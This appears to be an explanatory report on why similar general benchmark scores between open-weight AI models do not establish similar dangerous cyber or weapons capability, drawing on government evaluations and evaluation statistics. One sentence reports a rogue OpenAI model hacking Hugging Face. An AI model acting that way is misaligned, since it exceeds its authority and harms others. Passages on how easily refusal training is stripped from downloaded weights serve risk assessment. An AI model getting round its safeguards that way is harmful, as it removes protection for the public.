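# Benchmark Parity and Dangerous-Capability Parity Between Open-Weight AI Models

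## What is being compared and why

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it acquires in training, are available for anyone to download. Anyone with a large enough computer can then run and modify the model. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and customers reach it through an interface that the developer controls. The strongest models have mostly been closed, but the gap in capability has shrunk, and PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* described it as narrowing again in early November 2026. As open models improve, they could give better help to someone who wants to build a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network.

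Developers who publish weights often answer this worry by saying that a comparable model is already available, so their release changes little. If an attacker can already download something just as useful, withholding a second copy protects nobody. The Beijing company Moonshot AI took a related position when it announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Read literally, that standard is loose because the absolute frontier includes closed models, whose owners can monitor their users and cut them off. A release could stay well below that frontier and still be the best hacking tool that anyone can download. Whether a comparison is reassuring therefore depends largely on which model the assessor chooses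 and what exactly the assessor compares.

The quantity in dispute is marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already make possible. As a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

A new model's marginal risk is the harm an attacker could do with it minus the harm they could do with everything else available to them, including textbooks, search engines, hired experts and older models. Some developers have written marginal risk into their release policies. A single comparable model matters to this calculation only if it would be as useful to the attacker as the new one.

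### What publishing the weights removes

A company that hosts its own model can log requests, screen them with a second model, ban accounts, repair broken safeguards and, in the worst case, withdraw the model. All of these measures require control over the machine that runs the model. A developer permanently loses that control when it publishes the weights, because users can share copies and run them on private systems that nobody monitors, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Moonshot can still sell access to its models after publishing them, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, and a developer can keep filters on its own hosted copy, but users blocked by those filters can download the model instead.

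Once someone downloads a model, the only protections left are those in the weights themselves. One is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, though UK AISI considers it often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, takes the same view in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026): people who host a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists clever prompting. Another protection is missing knowledge. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an attacker who wants the lost ability has to restore it, which may take more resources than unlocking an ability the model already has.

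Outsiders can seldom check such a claim against a model's training data or development history. An open-weight release need not include either, which Scientific American says distinguishes it from a fully open-source release. Assessors therefore have to test the finished model.

### Two kinds of parity

A general benchmark is a public test of broad ability in areas such as science, mathematics or coding, and people use its scores to rank models. Two models have *benchmark parity* when they score about the same on general benchmarks. They have *dangerous-capability parity* when they give a specified attacker about the same help towards a specified harm, at similar cost, after any modification the attacker could make to them.

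The second definition is longer because each part of it can change whether two models count as equal. An explanation that would set a novice on the right path is of little use to the virologists in a state laboratory. Two models can match in chemistry but differ in network intrusion. Some attackers cannot afford a model that is equally helpful at fifty times the price. And since an attacker can retrain a downloaded model, the comparison has to consider both models after the retraining that attacker would do, regardless of how they behaved at release.

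Two models can have benchmark parity without dangerous-capability parity. Suppose anyone can already download a model called Alder, and the developer of another model, Birch, wants to publish it too, pointing out that both score 90% on a science exam and 75% on a coding test. Two extortionists with ordinary IT skills and a few thousand dollars want to use one of these models to lock up the files of a mid-sized company. The intrusion takes thirty steps in a row, and one failed step ends it. If Alder gets each step right 95% of the time and Birch 99%, the chance of finishing is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, with Alder and 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, with Birch.

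On any single step the two models are four points apart, and short tests can easily miss a gap of that size. When CAISI ran a well-known coding benchmark on two real open-weight models, the standard errors were 2.0 and 2.8 points. The arithmetic is crude because it treats the steps as independent and allows no retries. Retries would help Alder where its failures are due to chance, but much less if it lacked a skill that one of the steps requires.

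Suppose also that Alder's developer removed virology papers from the training data and Birch's did not. On a science exam with three virology questions among two hundred, this could lower Alder's score by at most 1.5 percentage points. But the missing knowledge might be the only difference between the models that matters to someone seeking help with a virus. Conversely, one model may be far better at mathematics while both are equally useful, or equally useless, to the extortionists.

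Real score tables contain similar pairs. In the table ITHome reprinted in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are half a point apart on graduate-level science questions but more than 28 points apart on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. The size of the second gap deserves some caution because the test is a model developer's own.

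### Four things to compare, and their price

An assessor can compare two models' general scores, weapons-relevant knowledge, reliability over long tasks, and the durability of their safety training. General scores show whether the models are broadly similar in ability, and so whether a closer comparison is worth making. Tests of weapons-relevant knowledge show whether a model could supply expertise that an attacker lacks, such as a workable laboratory procedure or a diagnosis of why an experiment failed. Long tasks show whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish or needs a skilled person's help. Tests of the safety training show how much work an attacker must do to remove or bypass it and use the model's other abilities.

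No single kind of test covers all of this. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes automatically marked question sets, long written tasks such as laboratory protocols, and simulated environments in which a model has to act. AISI's specialists also attack safeguards directly, and its uplift studies measure how much better people do with a model's help. The results form a hazard profile, which lists threats, reliability, cost and durability of safeguards separately. Merging them into one score would bring back the problem with Alder and Birch.

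All four comparisons depend on cost. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), cost about $46 on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on another, DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make 38 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with GLM-5.2. As with Alder, whether the extra attempts would make up for any gap in reliability depends on why the cheaper model fails.

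Hardware also affects who can use a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to four bits each still leaves 1.4 terabytes, which ITHome judges practically impossible to run on a single consumer machine. By contrast, Muse Glimmer, which the American company Meta released in August 2026, is meant to run on a personal computer with one graphics card, according to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. People who don't own the hardware for the largest models can rent it. Retraining a model generally takes more computing power than running it, so an attacker who can run a model may still lack the computing power to modify it.

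### The models and their testers

Four models recur in the published comparisons, and a fifth joined them in the autumn of 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI (United States) | August 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | April 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI (China) | 16 June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 16 July 2026 as a hosted service, weights due by 27 July |
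| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 24 October 2026 as a hosted service, weights by 5 November |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is included for two reasons. First, it is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights have been released. Second, Moonshot compared it with a similar version made without removing cyber data, which offers a rare chance to see what such filtering does. Nobody had independently verified the company's figures when The Indian Express reported them.

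Other autumn releases have a weaker claim to inclusion. Mistral, a French company, published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4. Meta released Muse Spark Open while keeping a more advanced model closed, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* describes. Both could be compared in the same way, but they came out after the summer's government comparisons and so far provide little evidence about hazard.

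Two government bodies, CAISI and UK AISI, have done much of the public testing. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but its earlier work carries the old name. UK AISI has tested advanced models since November 2023 and studied more than 30 of them in its first two years. The two bodies worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, which appeared on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch and four days before the deadline for releasing its weights.

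That timing is tight, and American practice does not guarantee even that much notice. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers that it would not put open-weight models through voluntary safety tests, Business Standard reported. CAISI's parent institute can publish testing guidelines but cannot make them binding, according to Just Security. For GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the published weights and ran them on its own servers, which any competent laboratory with the hardware can do. Irregular, a private security evaluator, also used a self-hosted copy of Kimi K3 for its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

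Outside testers matter because developers choose what to report. CAISI found that Z.ai published coding results for GLM-5.2 but none for cyber ability or safeguards. Government testers also want questions that no model has been trained on. The head of policy at Scale AI, a company that builds evaluations, told FedScoop that it worked with CAISI on a set of 600 chemistry questions and kept the data private to keep it out of models' training.

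### What open weights are good for

Publishing a model's weights can still be worthwhile. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines sends no data back to the developer, can adapt the model to its own work and pays only for computing. No provider can alter or retire its copy. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, and UK AISI says this is true of part of its own work.

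Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objects on political grounds to the idea that safety requires "an extreme concentration of power" in a few companies. Open-weight models also help defenders. According to Business Standard, Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models and code, used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself when a rogue OpenAI model hacked it, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Moonshot makes a similar argument about older software that few people inspect.

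The argument from availability applies to these benefits too. If Alder already does nearly everything Birch can do, releasing Birch adds little danger, but also little benefit to the hospital or software maintainer that could have used Alder. A developer therefore cannot fairly weigh its model's whole benefit against only the added risk.

### The order of work

Testing the claim starts with specifying the attacker and the harm. A description such as "two people with ordinary IT skills, $5,000 and a month, who want to encrypt a company's files" is specific enough to test, unlike "malicious actors". The description determines which skills matter, how much retraining to allow and what hardware to assume. A different attacker or harm needs a separate comparison.

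The assessor then tests both models under the same conditions, including any modifications the attacker could afford to make. To compare the models, the assessor needs an equivalence margin, the largest difference that will still count as no difference. The assessor should set this margin before the results come in, because almost any gap can look small to someone who hopes to publish. The release decision comes last, when the assessor weighs the measured difference for each threat against what the new model would add for everyone else.

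## What similar scores on general benchmarks show

A developer who cites benchmark parity as a reason to publish is predicting that an attacker would find the two models about equally useful. This is a sensible starting point, because a model that beats another on one test usually beats it on others, including tests of dangerous knowledge.

### The case for the prediction

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured the pattern using the scores of 26 chat models, which are trained to follow instructions, on twelve general benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variance between models as possible. That sum accounted for 70.8% of the variance. In a separate set of 27 base models, which lack the extra training, the corresponding figure was 78.3%. Both figures would have been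 far lower if the twelve benchmarks had tested unrelated skills.

Ren and colleagues treated this sum as a capability score and compared it with results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models with higher capability scores generally had more hazardous knowledge, with rank correlations of 0.875 for biology, 0.811 for chemistry and 0.860 for cybersecurity. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. (The paper prints the three figures with a minus sign because it counts hazardous knowledge as a lower safety score.) The general benchmarks correlated less with one another, at 0.675 on average, but this comparison favors the capability score because a sum of twelve tests is steadier than any single test. The amount of computing used in training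 predicted hazardous knowledge about as well as the capability score did, which is consistent with more training improving nearly everything at once.

These models were small by today's standards, and WMDP tests knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. The capability score also predicted the strength of safeguards poorly. Across three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get past a model's refusal training), the correlation between capability and resistance ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, so more capable models were, if anything, less resistant.

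Studies of newer models still find one large factor, but their estimates of its size differ. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers the most models, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers the fewest. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers the widest range of tests.

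| Study | Benchmarks | Models | Variance captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, chat models | 12 | 26 | 70.8% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 10 | 156 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | drawn from a set of 39 | those with at least 8 scores | about half |

The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. The 90% figure comes from five tests made up of exam questions and short programming exercises, and two of the five are mathematics tests. Epoch AI's data also include tests of operating a computer, understanding video and playing a factory-building game. Even in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one programming test and one test of hard general knowledge correlated at only 0.04, though some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models.

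Researchers have not settled how many factors there are, either. The *ADELE technical blog* cites a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another study that found a single general factor. Some apparent ability may also be an effect of test format. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), principal component analysis includes the quirks of individual tests, such as unusual instructions, in its estimates of ability, while other factor models treat them as error.

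Even so, models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Epoch AI compared the rankings that different benchmarks produce and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds.

### How much a tie leaves open

Two models with equal general scores can still differ considerably in a hazardous ability, even when that ability is highly correlated with general ability. If the correlation is *r*, the spread in the hazardous ability among models with identical general scores is √(1 − *r*²) times the spread among all models. For biology, where Ren and colleagues found their strongest correlation, 0.875, that fraction is 0.48. Models that tie on general ability would therefore differ in hazardous biology knowledge by about half as much as models picked at random. For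 a correlation of 0.73, the fraction is 0.68.

These figures are rough because the formula is meant for linear correlations, whereas these are rank correlations, and because some of the leftover spread is measurement noise. But a parity claim is about models whose general scores match, so the dispute is entirely about the leftover spread.

The published correlations probably also overstate how well general scores separate models of the same generation. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of dates tend to show higher correlations, and one of the tests in its comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test will rank those two correctly, and such easy pairs raise the correlation, but two models in a release dispute are often only months apart.

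How far to trust the prediction in a new case depends on why abilities rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer can only raise or lower performance on all of them together. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one a developer could leave out one ability, as Moonshot tried to do by filtering cyber data, or invest heavily in one, without changing the general score much.

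Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. After removing the general factor, it found a second, smaller factor that separates Anthropic's Claude models from most of OpenAI's. Relative to their overall level, the Claude models were good at tasks that involve acting in software and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. This factor was only borderline significant. But a long cyberattack also consists of acting in software, so a general score may be a poor measure of a model's ability to carry one out.

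### Tests that models have outgrown

Epoch AI finds that general benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores bunch together at the top. In its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI compared the model with Mythos Preview, a much stronger closed model from Anthropic.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
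|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | school mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | school mathematics | 98.6 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| PUMaC 2024 | school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| FrontierScience | olympiad science | 74.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software | 75.3 | 89.6 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | building exploits | 21.4 | 57.2 |
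| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 |

On the first four rows alone, the two models look equally capable. Their GPQA Diamond scores are 1.5 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, so it gives no reason to think either is better. On ExploitBench the gap is 35.8 points, about 25 times its standard error. ExploitBench tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a copy of V8 that contains it and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The model earns credit in stages, from reaching the faulty code up to running arbitrary code.

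The statistical model that CAISI uses to combine its results shows why the upper rows conceal so much. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. If two models' abilities are one unit apart, they succeed 50% and 73% of the time on a task whose difficulty equals the weaker model's ability, and 95% and 98% of the time on a task three units easier. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 23 points on the first task and three points on the second. On a 30-question test like OTIS-AIME, three points is less than one question.

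The flat part at the bottom can also hide differences between models, because two models that both fail an attack may be at quite different distances from succeeding. Assessors of dangerous capability are more likely to meet this problem at the bottom than at the top. In the July 2026 test by UK AISI and CAISI, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 reached the top level of ExploitBench, full control of the target program, on any of the 41 flaws, so both would score zero if only complete successes counted. When partial progress was counted, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

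Nobody can download Mythos Preview, so no developer could cite it as an available alternative. But open-weight models can also have similar general scores and different cyber scores. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, against 89.0% for DeepSeek V3.1. On CVE-Bench, a cyber test, the scores were 50.5% and 36.7%. All seven models in that evaluation fell within five points of one another on MMLU-Pro but spanned 40 points on CVE-Bench, so an assessor could have learned almost nothing about any two models' relative cyber ability from a tie on MMLU-Pro.

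The remedy is to use tests on which the models score in the middle of the range. FrontierScience covers much the same subjects as GPQA Diamond but is harder, and the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview is 8.5 points on FrontierScience, compared with 1.5 on GPQA Diamond.

### Who chose the tests

A developer can report accurate benchmark scores that still make its model look closer to the leading models than it is. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives an example. V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models released about two months earlier, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, but only about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's benchmarks.

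CAISI ran V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond and reproduced DeepSeek's own result. The disagreement came from the choice of tests. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and DeepSeek could not simply have trained on two of them, PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, and ARC-AGI-2, a restricted set of abstract puzzles.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 46% | 32% |
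| PortBench | 44% | 60% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | no score |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 87% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| CAISI's overall ability score | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 |

On a simple average of all nine tests, V4 Pro clearly trails Opus 4.6, 72.1 to 76.9. CAISI says that DeepSeek's report did not feature the tests in the first three rows, which include the only hacking test in the table. Without those three tests, the models are roughly at parity, with V4 Pro at 87.8 and Opus 4.6 at 87.2.

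Contamination is harder to detect than selection. A model can score well from memory if its training data included a benchmark's questions or answers. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which is private. Contamination would produce that pattern, but so would a harder test on which a weaker model falls further behind. GPT-5.4 mini is a useful comparison because CAISI rates its overall ability close to V4 Pro's. It scores 32 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, and V4 Pro scores 30 points lower. If V4 Pro had memorised SWE-Bench, GPT-5.4 mini would have to have done so to about the same extent. The table therefore gives good reason to distrust a lead on public tests, but it does not show that DeepSeek trained on the answers.

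Other developers' claims have had the same problem. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, yet CAISI found the model significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6. In *Import AI 465*, Clark called Kimi K3's scores on the usual benchmarks exceptionally strong but suspected "benchmaxxing", tuning a model to popular tests at the expense of wider ability. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, a competitor, and he was describing an impression. The joint government test gives his suspicion some support, since Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench and the leading American models scored 76.2%. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* likens public benchmarks to "take-home tests" on which cheating is fairly easy.

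Inflated scores for a model that is already available can hide the danger a new release would add. Suppose a developer wants to publish a model with the abilities of Opus 4.6. It argues that the release would be redundant because V4 Pro is already available, and cites DeepSeek's table as proof that the two are equal. But on CAISI's hacking test the new model would solve 46% of the puzzles and V4 Pro about 32%, so the release would add hacking ability that DeepSeek's table doesn't show. An assessor should be at least as suspicious of the comparator's scores as of the new model's.

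This kind of check has become harder to get from the US government. CAISI's successor, CAISSI, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If that continues, assessors will have to rely more on UK AISI, private testers and the developers' own tables.

### What an average loses

Combining even sound scores from well-chosen tests into a single number can mislead. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 by one to five points on all three mathematics tests, but trails it by 14 points on hacking puzzles and 16 on PortBench. In an average, its strength in mathematics offsets some of its weakness in hacking, even though that strength is no use to someone who wants to break into a network.

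CAISI's overall ability score is more refined than a plain average, because it takes the difficulty of each task into account. It comes from the formula above. Dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure gives the odds, and under that formula the odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels:

odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = e^(θ_A − θ_B)

CAISI then scales the scores so that a 400-point difference means tenfold odds, as in chess ratings, which makes the ratio of two models' odds 10^(difference ÷ 400). V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.4 mini has 749, so V4 Pro's odds of solving any task should be 10^(51/400), or about 1.34, times GPT-5.4 mini's. On a task that GPT-5.4 mini solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 57% of the time. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the difference is 51 ± 54 points, so the two models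 could well be equal on this scale. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds should be about 3.1 times V4 Pro's.

The difficulty cancels because it is the only property of a task that the formula includes. The formula therefore implies that two models with the same θ have the same chance of success on every task, and that a model with a higher θ has a better chance on every task. If one model is better at mathematics and the other at hacking, no pair of θ values can describe both correctly.

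In an invented example, two models attempt the same 100 mathematics tasks and 100 hacking tasks, all equally difficult. The first solves 90 of the mathematics tasks and 10 of the hacking tasks, and the second solves 50 of each. When models attempt the same tasks, the fitted θ depends only on how many they solve (after any weighting). Both models solve 100 of the 200 tasks, so they receive the same score, even though the second solves five times as many hacking tasks. CAISI gives equal weight to five domains, including cyber, so hacking accounts for only a fifth of the result.

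CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking shows this kind of difference between two other open-weight models, gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1. On all six tests of software engineering, knowledge and mathematics, gpt-oss scored lower than DeepSeek V3.1, by 3.5 to 12.2 points. It scored higher on both cyber tests, 42.2% to 36.7% on CVE-Bench and 49.5% to 40.0% on Cybench. On the available cyber evidence, a developer with a model like gpt-oss would have been wrong to argue from general scores that DeepSeek V3.1 already offered attackers more. CAISI gave no error margins for these scores, so the lead on CVE-Bench in particular may be partly due to chance.

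General scores can be most misleading for specialised models. Epoch AI cautions that its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), may give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. A model trained mainly for computer intrusion could therefore look weak and harmless if judged by its general score.

### When the averaging model fills in the score

GPT-5.4 mini and V4 Pro, which are nearly tied in overall ability, both score 32% on hacking in the V4 Pro table. CAISI marks V4 Pro's score as imputed because it tested the model on a subset of the 285 hacking puzzles and used item response theory to estimate the full score. Because one score is an estimate, the tie suggests dangerous-capability parity but doesn't establish it.

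For this kind of imputation, the assessor generally estimates a model's θ from the tasks it has attempted, then uses σ(θ − δ) to calculate its chance of solving each of the others. As an invented example, suppose that V4 Pro had attempted 100 of the puzzles and solved 25, and that the formula gave it an average chance of 36% on the other 185. Its estimated score would be (25 + 66.6) ÷ 285, or about 32%, although it had solved only 25% of those it attempted. CAISI did not publish the size of the actual subset or the model's result on it, and its July table repeats the 32% without a margin of error.

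The estimate's reliability depends on which tasks CAISI used to estimate θ. If it used all five domains, V4 Pro's mathematics and science results helped to set its hacking score, and the tie with GPT-5.4 mini comes partly from their near-tie in general ability. If CAISI used only cyber tasks, the estimate is sounder but still assumes that the same puzzles are hard for V4 Pro as for other models. Either way, the method fills gaps in the data by assuming the regularity that a parity test is supposed to check. The 32% is a reasonable placeholder in a broad survey of V4 Pro's abilities, but it is weak evidence that V4 Pro matches any other model at hacking or that it trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points.

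The ability score also leaves out price, which limits how many attempts an attacker can afford. CAISI compared what V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini cost to run on seven benchmarks, counting only tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

### Separate scores for separate abilities

Scoring cyber ability separately can reveal differences that an overall score hides. CAISI fits one item response model to all its tests and another to its cyber tests alone. GLM-5.2's overall ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its cyber ability resembled that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The difference is small, but it should worry an assessor because GLM-5.2's overall level slightly understated its hacking ability.

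Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber on the same scale as its general index. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model at 160, but less well elsewhere. A cyber score well above a model's general score would suggest that general parity understates the hazard. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on the cyber index, with a score that matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

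Even a cyber index is an average. Epoch AI's index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, which Epoch AI says mostly measure how well a model can construct exploits. An attacker must also find a weakness to exploit, and a model could be much better at one task than the other. Kimi K2 Thinking led DeepSeek V3.1 by nearly 14 points on CVE-Bench, but both scored 40.0% on Cybench. Whether the two models are equally good at hacking depends on which test is closer to the attack in question.

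## Testing both models alike and deciding what counts as equal

A model's score depends on how the assessor runs the test, even when the test closely resembles the attack in question. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it in CAISI's own assessment, released on 17 July 2026 (NIST, 2026), and 24% in a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, released six days later. The Decoder gives the later score as 24.4%. Both assessments used the same model and the same 41 software flaws. Neither assessment explains the difference, and only the earlier one describes its settings.

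The joint assessment put Kimi K3 7.8 points above GLM-5.2. Combining Kimi K3's score from that assessment with GLM-5.2's score from the earlier document would wrongly give a gap of 10.8 points.

Chance may be part of the explanation. CAISI gives its 21.4% a standard error of 0.9. If the later score has the same error, the two are 2.4 standard errors apart, which would happen by chance about once in fifty repeats. But the 0.9 is doubtful. Treating the test's 16 stages, on 41 flaws in three runs, as 1,968 independent results gives the same figure, and this calculation also reproduces CAISI's published standard errors for three other models. The stages are not independent, because a model that fails one rarely reaches the next. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics warns that common methods can rest on hidden assumptions and misstate uncertainty.

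### Settings that change a score

After a joint exercise with its Singapore counterpart, UK AISI repeated a lesson from earlier rounds, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 illustrates most of the methodological choices. The first is the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. CAISI mostly used ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. For ExploitBench, it adapted ReAct to match the official version of the test, allowed 300 messages per flaw and turned on the AutoNudge feature.

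Nudges of this kind can create or remove a difference between two models. In *ExploitBench*, the paper that introduced the test, Lee and Brumley (2026) ran each model with and without coaching, meaning automatic reminders to a model that has stalled, stopped early or used most of its turns. Without coaching, the open-weight model GLM 5.1 gained controlled access to memory inside the engine on three flaws, and Kimi K2.6 on none. With coaching, both reached three. A difference of three flaws out of 41 could be luck, but coaching had bigger effects on larger models. GPT-5.5 went from 13 flaws to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, and about three times as many interface failures cut its runs short. When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own tool, Codex, it took full control of the target on one flaw, which it never did in the other two setups, and the average run cost $10 instead of $51.

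The budget matters as much. CAISI stopped each attempt at a hacking puzzle after one million weighted tokens, which it counts as

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output is what the model writes, and unique input is text it reads for the first time. Total input counts text again each time the model rereads it, and an agent rereads its whole history at every step. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens and receives 2,000 new ones at each step. After 100 steps, it has written 100,000 tokens, read 200,000 new ones and taken in about 15 million in total. Together, these come to roughly 450,000 weighted tokens. After 200 steps, the weighted total is about 1.5 million, because total input grows with the square of the number of steps. The agent would run out of budget at around step 160. A model that writes more at each step, or takes more but smaller steps, would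 get less done before the cut-off.

Low token limits tend to make models look more alike. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of the institute's short cyber tasks were solved only after a model had used at least 10 million tokens, and newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. If a model's success rate is still rising when it reaches the limit, its score is a lower bound on what it can do. But a higher limit does not always change the comparison. When UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models.

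Assessors also differ in how they count repeated attempts. Lee and Brumley credit a model with a stage if any of three runs reaches it, whereas the public ExploitBench leaderboard, which Epoch AI uses, averages the runs. Many tests of agents report "pass@k", which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* tries. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, its chance of solving it in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. More tries can narrow or widen the gap between two models. Models that succeed 50% and 80% of the time are 30 points apart on one try and 12 points apart on three, while models that succeed 2% and 10% of the time are 8 points apart on one try and 47 points apart on ten. The number of tries in a test should match the number an attacker could make. Someone looking for a flaw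 in a program on their own machine can try many times, but an intruder who sets off an alarm may get only one chance.

Evaluators must also choose the numerical precision at which to run each model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with its weights rounded from 16 bits each to 8, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. Rounding halves the memory a model needs but can make it less capable. To check for this and for configuration errors, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's reported scores on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. It had done the same for V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond alone. These checks would catch a badly broken set-up, but both tests consist of short questions. A fault in how the server handles tool requests or long histories might not affect the scores, yet could still make a 300-message attack fail.

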